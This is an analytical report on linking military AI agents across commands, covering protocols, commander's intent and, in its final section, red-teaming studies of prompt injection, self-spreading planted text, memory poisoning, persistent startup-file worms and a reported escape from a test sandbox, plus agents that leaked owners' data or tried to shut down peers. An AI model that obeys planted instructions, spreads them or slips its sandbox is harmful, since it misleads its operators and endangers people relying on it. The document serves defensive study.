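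Some messages don't fit a form. B's officer might want to add: "Fill the ambulances first. We think the road may be unsafe after 0500, but the report is a day old." A designer could add fields for priority and for doubt about the road, but the officer would need to say something else the next night. A form long enough to cover every case gets filled in with default values. Giving the reason for a request also helps. If C's agent knows that the ambulances need 12,000 litres, it can send that amount at once and leave the rest for the morning.

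Combining text and structured data is the sensible choice here, and A2A allows both in the same message. However, the two can conflict, for example if the quantity field is 40,000 litres and the text adds "and another 10,000 if you can". A workable rule is that the fields set the limits, the text may explain or narrow them, and any conflict goes to a person. AGNTCY proposes a similar extension to A2A, in which a sender could declare the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow what the sender may do, and the receiver would still apply its own rules. Nobody has yet registered such an extension.

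Combining fields with text has drawbacks. As with permissions, a person should check the fields that a model has filled in, at least for large requests. The text can also still carry hostile instructions, a risk that using only fields would mostly remove.

### What the military tried before

In the late 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked on connecting agents built by different teams. Its Control of Agent Based Systems programme produced the CoABS Grid, software that let these agents register, find one another and exchange messages. From 2000 to 2002, the Coalition Agents Experiment used the Grid to link agents from laboratories and companies in several countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia. The scenario was a peacekeeping operation in Binni, an invented African country.

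The researchers grouped the agents into domains, which could follow national lines. Administrators wrote policies that controlled, for instance, which agents could message which others. Software outside the agents enforced these policies, whether or not the agents understood or agreed with them. In one demonstration, an agent from an unreliable partner tried to use up a host computer's capacity, and the system cut that agent's share. In another, a country joined the coalition late, and the team connected that country's agents during the operation.

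The technical idea worked under scripted conditions with the developers on hand. The agents did narrow jobs and sent fairly predictable messages, so the result is weaker evidence that the idea would work for agents built on language models. Researchers kept developing the policy software for years, but the armed forces never adopted the Grid as their common network. The lesson for B and C is where to put the rules. C should enforce its 90,000-litre reserve in software that its agent cannot change.

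Battle Management Language is a format for military orders and reports that sets out who does what, where, when and why. US Army researchers and their partners developed it from about 2000 because officers wrote orders in prose, and operators had to retype them so that training simulations could carry them out. Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb later gave the language a formal grammar. An order begins with the task verb, then names the unit that gives the task and the unit that receives it, followed by the place, the times, the reason and a label. The reason can cite another task's label, so software can trace a supply run to the attack it supports.

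NATO research groups used a coalition version of the language to connect several nations' command systems and simulations. A headquarters could write an order once, and another country's simulated units would carry it out and report back. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization later merged the language with a format for describing scenarios and approved the result as C2SIM in 2020. NATO groups have tested C2SIM in interoperability exercises.

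C2SIM has been used mostly in simulation, training and experiments. Each command system needed software to translate its data into the standard, and that software had to be updated whenever the system or the standard changed. The format also expressed tasks far better than their purpose. A link to another task could show what a delivery supports, but commanders still sent their wider intent as prose. B and C could nevertheless use C2SIM's vocabulary for units, places and times in the data part of an A2A message. A2A would add support for refusals and counter-offers, which a format for orders needs less.

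### MATHBAC and languages people cannot read

DARPA returned to agent communication in April 2026 with a programme called Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC). According to DARPA's summary page, *MATHBAC*, agents have to use human language and designers combine them by trial and error, so the results are inefficient and hard to apply to new problems.

The full announcement, DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), is less critical of human language. It describes natural language as helpful because it gives all agents a common medium, and it limits the first phase to natural language and numbers. The second phase may include an entirely new language. The announcement more strongly criticizes the design of today's protocols, which fix the form and sequence of messages but leave people to set by hand how agents interpret them.

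The programme has two tracks. The first seeks mathematics for designing communication protocols, including ways to decide how many agents a team needs and which should talk to which at each stage. Researchers on this track must show that their designs raise success rates, save time and carry over to related tasks. The second track studies what agents communicate, and tries to extract general principles from data for them to share. Its researchers must first rediscover a known scientific law using agents trained only on literature from before its discovery, and then find a new law.

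MATHBAC's stated aim is scientific discovery. The announcement lists military strategy among the fields that might benefit, but it restricts the work to the sciences, partly because answers there are easier to check. When a prospective bidder asked about logistics and cybersecurity, DARPA (2026) replied that merely applying existing AI to such a field would not fit the program. Work was planned to start on 15 September 2026, with up to $2 million for each first-phase award. On that schedule, the evaluators would release their test problems in spring 2027 and the second phase would end in mid-2029, so anyone connecting agents now has to do it without MATHBAC's results.

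One of DARPA's goals is a way to confirm that the receiving agent has understood a message, which would help B and C directly. Present protocols confirm only that the message arrived. Radio operators do a crude version of this check when they read a message back to the sender. Similarly, C's agent could return the request in its own fields, and B's software could compare them with the original. That would catch gallons read as litres, but not an error that both sides share.

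The announcement cites two precedents for a new language: Facebook's negotiating chatbots and a Google translation system that formed its own internal language. Such a language would appeal to a military user because it saves bandwidth. Suppose the structured fuel request takes 500 bytes and its access token 1,000, and the radio carries 2,400 bits a second. The message then takes 5 seconds to send. A code that squeezes the request into 50 bytes cuts this only to 3.5 seconds, because the token stays the same size. That saving makes no difference for a single request that C's commander must approve anyway, but over a thousand messages it frees 25 minutes of radio time.

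But B's duty officer can no longer read what B's agent asked for. A filter between networks can't check the message for secrets, and an investigator can't reconstruct the exchange a week later. A second model could translate the message, but the officer would have no way to tell if the translation was wrong.

Agents don't need to invent their own language to keep messages short. Link 16, the data link that many NATO aircraft and ships use, packs tracks and commands into short fixed codes that people can't read directly. A standard defines every code, so any conforming terminal can turn it into a display, and engineers can decode a recording later. Two commands short of bandwidth could agree on similar codes for their fuel requests. A language that agents work out among themselves has no such standard, so the bandwidth saving would have to be very large to justify using one for anything that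 moves fuel or weapons.

### Classification labels and boundaries

A classification label records how secret a message is and who may receive it. NATO has standard formats for writing such a label and for binding it to the data, so that a recipient can detect changes to either. A2A has no field for a label, so B and C would have to define an extension. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent should ignore an optional extension it does not support and carry on, so C's agent might process a SECRET request as if it had no label. To prevent this, C's agent can list the label extension as required on its card, and B's agent can refuse to send to any agent whose card does not list it.

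Networks at different classification levels normally connect through a guard, a device that inspects each message before letting it pass. Structured messages make this inspection feasible because the guard can check that the quantity is a number and that the label permits release. Free text could mention a unit's location anywhere, so a person or a model needs to review it. If B is on the more secret network, B's agent could send only the fields across and keep the explanation on its own network. Some connections let data through in only one direction, so they can carry a stock report but not a request that needs an answer.

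A series of messages can reveal information that labels on individual messages don't account for. If C's agent refuses 40,000 litres, then 35,000, and accepts 30,000, B's agent has learned roughly what C can spare. C could limit the number of attempts, or answer every request above a threshold with "refer to duty officer". The agent card can also leak information, since an intruder can learn which command holds fuel from a card that any caller can read. A2A allows a fuller card for authenticated callers, so the public card can be almost empty.

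### Weak and broken links

Suppose B's agent calls C's "reserve fuel" tool and the link fails before the reply arrives. The current version of Model Context Protocol (MCP) cannot resume the reply, and it requires B's agent to send the call again under a new message number. If C's server has already reserved 30,000 litres, the second call would reserve another 30,000. The request number in the structured message, B-0417, prevents this double reservation. It stays the same on every attempt, so C's server can recognise the repeat and return the first answer.

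A2A needs the same care, because it permits updates to arrive more than once. It offers three ways to follow a task, and the choice depends on the link. An open connection delivers updates fastest but drops when the radio link fails. C's system can instead send updates to an address that B registers. A2A advises against sending to private network addresses, to guard against misuse, but many internal networks use those addresses, so the engineers may need an approved exception. B's agent can also poll, asking for updates from time to time, which works over almost any link. From 0100 to 0600, polling every minute takes 300 queries, and polling every 15 minutes takes 20.

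If any message can be lost, no protocol can make both C and B certain that they have agreed. When C offers 30,000 litres and B accepts, C does not know whether the acceptance will get through, and B does not know whether C has received it. If C sends a confirmation, C cannot tell whether B has received that. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and they have proved that no number of messages solves it. The commands can only decide beforehand which mistake they prefer. C might hold the 30,000 litres until 0230 and release them if it has heard nothing, which risks leaving B short. Or C might send the trucks anyway, which risks a wasted journey on a bad road.

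## Stating a commander's intent so that agents can follow it

When a link fails or the situation changes, B's agent may have to choose what to do without being able to ask anyone. Armed forces prepare people for this with a commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for and how things should stand when it ends. As defined in the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), the statement should help subordinate and supporting commanders reach the desired result without further orders, even if the plan breaks down. In the Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024), it covers the method as well as the purpose and end state, and, where necessary, the resources and constraints.

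Intent is the basis of mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, while leaving them some freedom in how they do it. The UK Ministry of Defence (2022) describes mission command as decentralised decision-making that still responds to direction from above. The practice goes back to the 19th-century Prussian army, whose chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, trusted no plan beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

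In Australian doctrine, subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation. Then, if there is time, they report to the commander and recommend a course of action. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they act within the intent and report afterwards. Under the doctrine, commanders should censure inaction more severely than an honest error of judgement.

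The opposite of mission command is prescriptive command, in which the commander gives detailed orders and expects strict compliance. In 2024 the Australian Defence Force stopped treating mission command as its single approach and placed the two at either end of a spectrum. Its doctrine gives the 1918 attack on Hamel as an example. Lieutenant General John Monash preferred to send the tanks in first but let his subordinates choose an infantry-led attack. Once the fighting began, he made everyone keep to one plan. The doctrine recommends tighter control for some types of operation, including offensive cyber operations. A commander who gives an agent narrow, detailed orders is therefore still acting within doctrine.

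### What intent assumes about a subordinate

A statement of intent can be short because the subordinate already knows most of what it leaves out. According to the Marine Corps University's *The Cmdr's Intent*, its length and detail depend mainly on how long the commander has worked with these subordinates and how much operational experience they all have. The U.S. Army relies on common doctrine and schooling so that even hastily assembled units share a minimum of understanding. B's logistics officer would know, without being told, not to drain a field hospital's generator to fill the order.

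An agent has only part of this background. It may have learned published doctrine from its model's training data, but it has never been on an exercise with B's commander. A speculative article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes one possible remedy, an agent called Niner+ that would train beside one officer for years, learn how that officer thinks and check the officer's draft intent against orders from above. The article also raises the concern that the officer would lose practice in making decisions.

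Agents also have a good deal of common sense, but it is uneven. Cody Nichols, who has led military cyber missions, gave an example in War on the Rocks in August 2026. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who sees a captain do something difficult can usually assume that the captain can also do something easy, but it is unsafe to assume this of an agent.

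Agents cannot be held answerable for their decisions. Under US Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and subordinates answer to them for how they use that authority. An officer who gives away C's reserve has to explain why and may lose their post. Nobody can court-martial an agent, so the threat of punishment does not make it careful.

### Why ordinary language misleads

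Trained people misunderstand one another too, and they disagree about what an intent statement is. Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, collected descriptions from US combat arms officers at two Army schools. The officers differed on whether it should have two elements or five, and on whether the process should be structured or informal. At an Army training centre, observers saw company commanders put so much guidance under the heading "Commander's Intent" that it merged with the plan. Dotterer, in *Commander's Intent*, links this to poor results. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, said that many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*.

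In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a study for the Australian Army, Freestone blames ordinary language itself. Drawing on linguistics, computer security and military history rather than an experiment, Freestone argues that words and sentences often have several meanings and that listeners have to supply whatever the speaker leaves out. The charge of the Light Brigade in 1854, one of Freestone's examples, shows both weaknesses. Lord Raglan ordered the cavalry to stop the enemy carrying away "the guns". From the heights he could see which guns he meant, but the cavalry's commander in the valley could not, and the brigade charged the wrong ones.

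Programming languages avoid ambiguity because each symbol has one meaning and the programmer has to spell everything out. Military speech lies between programming languages and everyday language. Phonetic alphabets, brevity codes, fixed formats for orders and the habit of reading messages back reduce ambiguity, but soldiers fill the remaining gaps from their training. In an example Freestone quotes, people with a common background do not need to be told to avoid casualties.

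An agent runs into the same gaps when it turns an order into an exact command for another program. Freestone gives the example of a user who asks for a flight "next Wednesday, some time around 7". The booking system needs one date and one departure, so the agent must ask the user or guess.

Freestone concludes that the army should limit agents to low-stakes office work and forbid them to issue orders or communicate with each other. Anyone who followed this advice would not connect B and C at all. Freestone expects models to improve but says the language will not. That is a good reason to check how an agent has understood an order, but it does not show that agents can never follow one, because people command other people in the same language. The argument also assumes that agents are worse than trained people at filling the gaps, and that can change. According to Nichols, models in 2023 completed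 about half of the tasks that take an expert four minutes, and by 2026 they could complete about half of those that take more than 16 hours. But such tests have a definite measure of success, which a commander's intent often lacks.

Of Freestone's remedies, the back brief is probably the most useful to B. In a back brief, subordinates tell the commander what they have understood and what they plan to do. In the US Army's example, from 1864, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and left the method to him. Sherman replied with a plan and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. This showed that he had worked out what the order implied, which repeating it would not have done.

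A good paraphrase is weaker evidence when it comes from an agent, because a language model can reword an order well and still act differently. B's duty officer could instead ask about particular cases, such as what the agent will do if C offers 18,000 litres or if the road closes at 0400. A wrong answer exposes a misunderstanding while there is still time to correct it, but, as Freestone warns, a back brief cannot ensure that the agent will do what it has described.

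### Writing intent in a formal grammar

Michael Hieb and Ulrich Schade, who developed the grammar for Battle Management Language, also tried to write intent in a formal language. In *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*, they argue that a tasking language can be both formal and highly expressive if it is based on linguistic principles. They think a shared data model, in which command systems exchange database entries, is too limited for this.

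They built on Lexical Functional Grammar, a linguistic theory that separates word order from the roles words play in a sentence, such as who acts and on what. Two of its principles are completeness, which requires a sentence to fill every role its verb needs, and coherence, which forbids roles the verb does not allow. The verb "supply", for example, could need a supplier, a recipient and an item. Software would then reject an order to supply diesel if it named no recipient or if it attached a target to the verb.

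In a language of this kind, B's end state might read "northern force, holds, diesel, 40,000 litres, at Crossing 3, at 0600Z". Software could compare this with incoming reports to check whether B had reached it. But the fuel could arrive on time in trucks that block the crossing, which would meet the stated conditions while defeating their purpose. Like any fixed form, the grammar also makes it hard to express degrees and reasons, as in "enough to keep the ambulances running, even if the advance has to wait".

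Older machines needed such precision because they could not plan, so someone had to break each order into steps they could carry out. An agent built on a language model can plan from a purpose stated in words. The same mix of fields and text therefore suits both a fuel request and a commander's intent, with the intent's limits in fields and its purpose in prose.

### A form for Command B

Here is how B's commander might fill in such a form:

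| Part | Command B's intent for its operations agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the northern force able to hold Crossing 3 and evacuate its wounded through the day. |
| End state | At 0600Z the force has 40,000 litres of diesel at Crossing 3, its ambulances are full and no trucks block the crossing. |
| Limits | Request support, never order it. Ask for no more than 40,000 litres in total, from all suppliers together. |
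| Priorities | First, 12,000 litres for the ambulances. Second, arrival by 0600Z. Third, quantity. |
| Authority | Commander B. The agent may accept any unconditional offer of 20,000 to 40,000 litres. It may promise nothing in return. |
| Expiry | 0600Z, or earlier if Commander B issues a new intent. |
| Stop and ask | If the best offer is below 20,000 litres or has conditions; if Command A changes its report; if the road becomes unsafe. If nobody answers within 20 minutes, accept up to 12,000 litres for the ambulances, provided the road is safe, and report it. |

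The purpose matters most when the agent cannot reach the end state. If the enemy destroys Crossing 3, fuel delivered there is useless, and the purpose gives the agent a reason to ask about another site. The form has no separate entry for method because the limits and priorities already narrow the agent's choices. It includes an expiry time because an old intent stays in an agent's stored record until someone removes it, whereas an officer would normally realise that last night's plan was over.

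The order of priorities could instead be a set of numerical weights, but weights allow trade-offs that the commander may not want. For example, suppose one supplier offers 12,000 litres for the ambulances and 8,000 for other vehicles, and another offers 6,000 and 30,000. If each thousand litres for the ambulances counts three points and each thousand for other vehicles counts one, the first offer scores 36 + 8 = 44 and the second scores 18 + 30 = 48. The second offer scores higher even though it leaves the ambulances half empty. Under a strict order of priorities, the agent would choose the first. But a strict order needs a stopping point, which is 12,000 litres in B's form. Without one, the agent would give up any amount of other fuel for one more litre for the ambulances.

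This is longer than the brief paragraph that the US Army recommends, but officers need to remember only the purpose and end state. The other entries are for the agent and the software that enforces its limits.

### When two commanders' intents conflict

C's intent includes keeping its reserve, so C can release only 30,000 of the 40,000 litres that B wants. The two agents can disagree about the remaining 10,000 litres even if both follow their instructions exactly.

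Under US Army doctrine, each commander's intent should fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, so the statements from B and C should both serve their common superior's purpose. C has a reason to use its reserve if the superior's intent puts the crossings first, and to keep it if that intent calls for an attack in the south tomorrow. Both agents should therefore have a copy of the superior's intent, although it will seldom settle a dispute over a particular 10,000 litres.

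The agents could bargain. B's agent is allowed to accept 20,000 litres or more, and C's agent is allowed to release up to 30,000, so they can settle on any amount in that range without asking a person. Bargaining can also produce solutions that aren't in the orders. For example, C might lend the extra 10,000 litres if B returned them at noon, though both commanders would have to approve this. But an agent told to get as much fuel as possible does better by overstating its need, and C's agent can't easily check. The result may also depend on which command has the better model, which has nothing to do with who needs the fuel.

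A fixed rule is faster and still works when the links are down. The rule "reserves come before requests" gives B 30,000 litres. The rule "urgent requests come before reserves" gives B all 40,000, including 10,000 from C's reserve. Ordinary software can apply either rule, and everybody knows the result in advance. But whoever wrote the rule did not know what would happen tonight. And if urgent requests always come first, staffs will soon mark every request urgent.

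The dispute could also go to the common superior, who can weigh the crossing against the reserve, but this takes time. If one duty officer received 50 such disputes in a night and spent ten minutes on each, they would take more than eight hours.

The best arrangement for B and C uses all three. The agents agree at once on the 30,000 litres that C can spare, and C prepares the trucks. They ask the superior's duty officer about the other 10,000. If loading and driving take three hours, C has to start by 0300 to arrive by 0600, so an officer who needs half an hour to answer must have the question by 0230. If no answer has come by 0300, C follows a fixed rule and sends 30,000 litres, leaving the reserve where it is. This arrangement follows from the way commanders already support one another, but nobody has shown in a trial that it works with agents.

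### How much latitude to give an agent

Nichols wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates and command them by intent, mainly because an enemy will cut communication links, and an agent that must wait for instructions is then useless. Nichols would have units qualify agents on each kind of task, run them on models the unit controls, and limit them with guardrails, restricted tools and kill switches. The commander would own all the risk, because an agent cannot be held accountable for what it does.

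The evidence comes from an experiment in Nichols's basement, where dozens of agents run on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. Nichols reports that, after some failures and refinement, the agents can follow intent, but gives no success rate. A bad purchase also does far less harm than a bad military decision, so the experiment shows that the approach is possible but not that it is safe for a military command to use.

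In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025), of the US National Defense University, see the same freedom as a danger. They write that a system that does something nobody programmed or expected can exceed the commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". The best argument for their view is that commands plan around one another. B can plan for a delivery of 30,000 litres or for a refusal, but not for an agent that diverts a third unit's convoy, even if the diversion is clever. Annett and Giordano add that a record of which data influenced a decision explains how the system reached it, but not whether it was justified.

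*Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 Breaking Defense article by the same two authors, argues that asking a person to approve the final step is too late, because earlier automated choices have already narrowed the options. It proposes building the commander's intent into the software beforehand as constraints and weights. In its model, A(f) describes an agent's behaviour by how quickly its parts change, from lasting objectives to rapid reactions. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the lasting objectives and strengthens or weakens the reactions to suit the circumstances. For C's agent, the reserve would be a lasting objective and a change of route would be a rapid reaction. The article does not explain how to calculate either function for a real agent, and weights can produce results like the half-empty ambulances.

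*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the commander set the purpose, the limits and the points at which the machine must report. It argues that this should replace "meaningful human control", which it describes as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, because such oversight is hard to maintain when an enemy jams the link.

One example is a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust could reveal its position, the vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and reports the change. Later a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for approval, but its message does not get through, so the vehicle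 takes the detour and the commander approves it afterwards.

The strongest argument for this model is that the vehicle acts alone on small matters, asks about larger ones and can still save the soldier when nobody answers. This closely follows Australian doctrine for people. But the order included no instructions for a failed link, and the vehicle chose well because the story was written that way. The paper also uses the story to support its view that machines can work from a commander's intent, a question that an earlier assessment had answered "yes and no". A real order would need to include instructions for when nobody answers, as the last entry in B's form does.

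These papers all keep people responsible and limit the machine. They differ most over what an agent should do when an event falls outside its orders and it cannot reach anyone. To test this, a commander could give the same intent to officers, to agents with latitude and to agents that must stop when unsure, and write down in advance what they should do in several situations that the order does not cover. Researchers would then cut the link and introduce those situations.

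If the agents with latitude matched the commander's answers about as often as the officers did, and their mistakes were no worse, that would support Nichols. Rare but severe mistakes, or sensible choices that upset other units' plans, would support Annett and Giordano. If most of the agents' mistakes happened beyond the points at which they had to report, and agents that got no reply then did something safe, that would support the model of Hepworth and colleagues.

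How often an agent must be right depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain from a right action compared with waiting, and L the loss from a wrong one. Acting is better than waiting on average if the probability of being right is greater than

L / (G + L)

If a wrong delivery does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent needs to be right more than half the time. If it does 19 times as much harm, the agent needs to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. Six successes in six attempts, as in the robotics task, are consistent with a true success rate as low as 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 95 per cent would take 59 successes in a row on the same kind of task. Until someone runs such trials, B's commander has reason to let the agent choose which depot to ask, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but not to let it promise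 another unit's trucks.

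## Protecting agents from hostile messages

In the written intent, B's commander told the operations agent to stop and ask if Command A changes its report. That instruction doesn't help if an enemy wrote part of the report. Suppose A's intelligence agent reads local web pages overnight, and one contains a planted sentence directing northern supplies to Crossing 5, which is within range of enemy guns. If A's agent copies the sentence into its report and B's agent acts on it, C receives a correctly signed request from a friendly command to send fuel to the wrong place.

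### How a friendly agent's message becomes hostile

This can happen through planted text, but also if someone alters the friendly agent's software, memory or standing instructions, or if an outsider tricks it into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how language models work. Ordinary computers have hardware barriers between programs and data. A language model takes in its orders, its stored record and web page text as a single stream of tokens (fragments of words), and nothing in its design reliably separates commands from material to read. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, but they cannot guarantee that it will never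 follow one. A's agent may also reword the planted text when passing it to B's agent, so the enemy's sentence could look like A's own assessment.

An attacker can also misuse a trusted agent's permissions without touching its credentials. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent did everything under its own name. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a similar misuse between agents in a laboratory. The attacker did not need to break into the agent with high privileges, because that agent trusted messages from its peers.

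False entries in shared memory last longer than messages. If A, B and C keep a common record of road conditions, one false entry can mislead every agent that consults the record, even days after the attacker has gone. Impersonation is a more familiar attack. An attacker may steal a key, register an agent under an official-sounding name, or record a genuine message and resend it later.

Information can also leak between classification levels, for example if C's agent can read a secret stock table and also answers questions from a less secret network. The Five Eyes guidance warns that poor separation lets an attacker who has entered one enclave (a closed-off part of a network) move into others.

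### Early experiments

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that planted text could copy itself from one model to the next. Lee and Tiwari built a chain in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and later agents refined its output. They ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When each agent received only part of the earlier conversation, self-copying text could travel further than other planted text, which often failed to get past the second agent.

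The researchers also simulated a town whose agents talked in random pairs. The planted text spread from one infected agent to all 10 agents in about five turns, and to all 20 in a larger town in about six. It spread this well only if it also caused the model that rated the importance of each memory to rate it highly. Otherwise the agents soon stopped recalling it and the infection died out. GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 did, but when it followed the text, it carried out the attack more accurately.

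*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied an attacker who splits a task between models. The attacker asked a strong model with good safeguards to write a sound program, then asked a weaker model to add a security flaw. With Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, this produced working code with the flaw in 43 per cent of 300 cases. Asking either model to do the whole job at once succeeded in under 3 per cent. GPT-4 graded the results.

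No agent injected instructions into another in that experiment, and Claude did nothing it should have refused. The same method could still work against several commands. An outsider might ask Command A's agent about roads, B's about timings and C's about truck numbers, then combine the three individually harmless answers into a convoy schedule. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this risk.

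### Networks of agents with different owners

More recent work is closer to B and C's situation. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with over 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, up to the GPT-5 class, and had built up weeks of conversation. In one test, the researchers sent one agent a message asking for its owner's private data and telling it to forward the request. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and every one disclosed data. It used over 100 model calls and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. On a military network, that traffic could also hold up genuine requests.

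In another test, the attacker told one agent that it was a newcomer's helper and should report back on the newcomer's set-up. The helper wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the newcomer, also an agent, gave away its owner's medical schedule and emergency contact. The attacker never contacted the newcomer, and nothing in the helper's questions pointed back to the attacker.

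The researchers also registered three fake auditors that vouched for one another. Many agents accepted this as confirmation, and one listed five of its contacts with summaries of their conversations. Others refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". B's agent would make the same mistake if it treated A's report as confirmed because two other agents that had read the same web page agreed with it. Some agents began to post warnings unprompted, and others later repeated them when refusing attacks that had worked before. These case studies show what can happen but not how often.

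A stronger model may not solve the problem. According to Microsoft Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injection in a simulated marketplace, but GPT-5 struggled in the network of agents. The two tests used different models and attacks, so they don't show that the network caused the difference. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites a more direct finding that models that resist an injected instruction may comply when a fellow agent makes the same request.

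*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested what happens when an outsider can edit something in an agent's memory. Twenty researchers interacted with agents that each had an owner, an email account and permanent storage. One researcher got an agent he or she did not own to save a link to a document, then later changed the document. The agent followed the new instructions in it, tried to shut down other agents, and shared the document with another agent without being asked.

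*AgentWorm* (2026) examined how one message can make an agent alter its own startup file and then pass the attack to other agents. The experiment ran 2,250 trials with five language models on OpenClaw, a widely available agent framework, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The full attack succeeded in 63 per cent of the trials. In all 90 trials that tested persistence, the planted text survived five restarts of the agent.

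Shared files can also carry an attack. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a planted file infected at least one assistant in 78 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model, though models differed more in how far the infection then spread. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, which suggests that repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed. One attack on agents connected through Agent2Agent failed in all five trials, but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times per trial.

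These experiments were all civilian, and researchers chose the attacks and the permissions, so a command cannot use the percentages to estimate its own risk. The experiments do show that an attack can pass from one owner's agent to another's with no further help from the attacker.

### What each defence stops, misses and costs

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured several defences separately and together. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 versions of each, on a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. When only written instructions protected the agents, 31.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. Adding four more defences cut this to 4.2 per cent, although the paper's figures for the separate categories of attack average closer to 3.2 per cent. The models were already old, and the attackers did not adapt to the defences.

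Each message first goes through the identity check, which stops impostors and, together with request numbers and expiry times, replayed messages. A signature added only 3 milliseconds per message. Paul and Nandy report that signing messages and recording their origin cut successful attacks between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent. B and C should not count on so large an effect, because an agent misled by planted text still signs its messages. The record of origin may help more, since B's software could use it to treat any change based on an open web page as unconfirmed.

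Next, the receiving system tries to separate data from instructions. Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that sent it, which reduced successful attacks by only 5 per cent. They also marked agents' text with a special symbol, but 76 per cent of attacks still got through once they had adapted the attack. Using both methods together stopped every attack Lee and Tiwari tried, but they had written those attacks by hand. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers tuned their attacks to 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90 per cent. Written warnings to the agents are also weak. In the AgentWorm trials, the best warning cut the attack success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent.

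Newer models are harder to fool. Dotterrer and colleagues report a success rate of just 1 per cent in one developer's internal tests. But if each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. An enemy can plant the same sentence on many pages.

B can separate the two more firmly by dividing the work between distinct roles, such as the "Reader" and "Actuator" that the Five Eyes guidance suggests. B's reader could open A's report but send only a few fixed fields, such as place, time and quantity. The planted sentence could still put the wrong crossing in the place field, but it could not add a new command. The extra model call usually takes seconds, and the fields leave out nuances in the report.

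The next defence is to check each message's content. Paul and Nandy's filter checked format and length and used a small model to look for instructions hidden in data. It cut the success rate of injections through documents and tools from 43 to 9.5 per cent and added 12 milliseconds per message. It also stopped 2.3 per cent of harmless messages. At that rate it would stop 23 of every 1,000 genuine messages, and an officer who spent ten minutes on each would need almost four hours to clear them. The filter also misses lies that contain no instruction, such as "Crossing 3 is closed". B has to check that claim against an independent source, like a drone image or a call to the unit there, which takes minutes or longer.

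Limiting what a message can trigger helps even after an agent has been fooled. When Paul and Nandy gave each agent only the tools its role required, every attempt to gain extra privileges failed, and the restriction added no delay. But attacks between agents succeeded as often as before, because an agent can do harm with the permissions it already has. C could also deliver only to places on a list that B's commander has signed, and limit how often agents may forward or repeat a request. Dotterrer and colleagues recommend the "Agents Rule of Two", under which no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions. B's operations agent has all three unless a separate reader handles A's reports.

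Isolation limits the damage further. In the AgentWorm trials, the full attack never succeeded when the agent ran in a temporary sandbox that kept it from changing files on the host computer. Sandboxes can fail, though. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, partly through a previously unknown software flaw. All these limits mainly hinder unusual requests. Even if B really needs fuel at Crossing 5, C's agent will refuse until B's commander adds it to the list.

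A person should approve any request for an irreversible act. The Five Eyes guidance advises that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which acts need approval. The approval screen should show the original source, because an officer who reads only the agent's summary may not learn that Crossing 5 is under fire and may approve a delivery they would otherwise stop. This check takes minutes, or longer if the officer is busy. For acts with moderate stakes, the guidance suggests approval by several agents. That is faster, but agents that rely on the same report can all make the same mistake.

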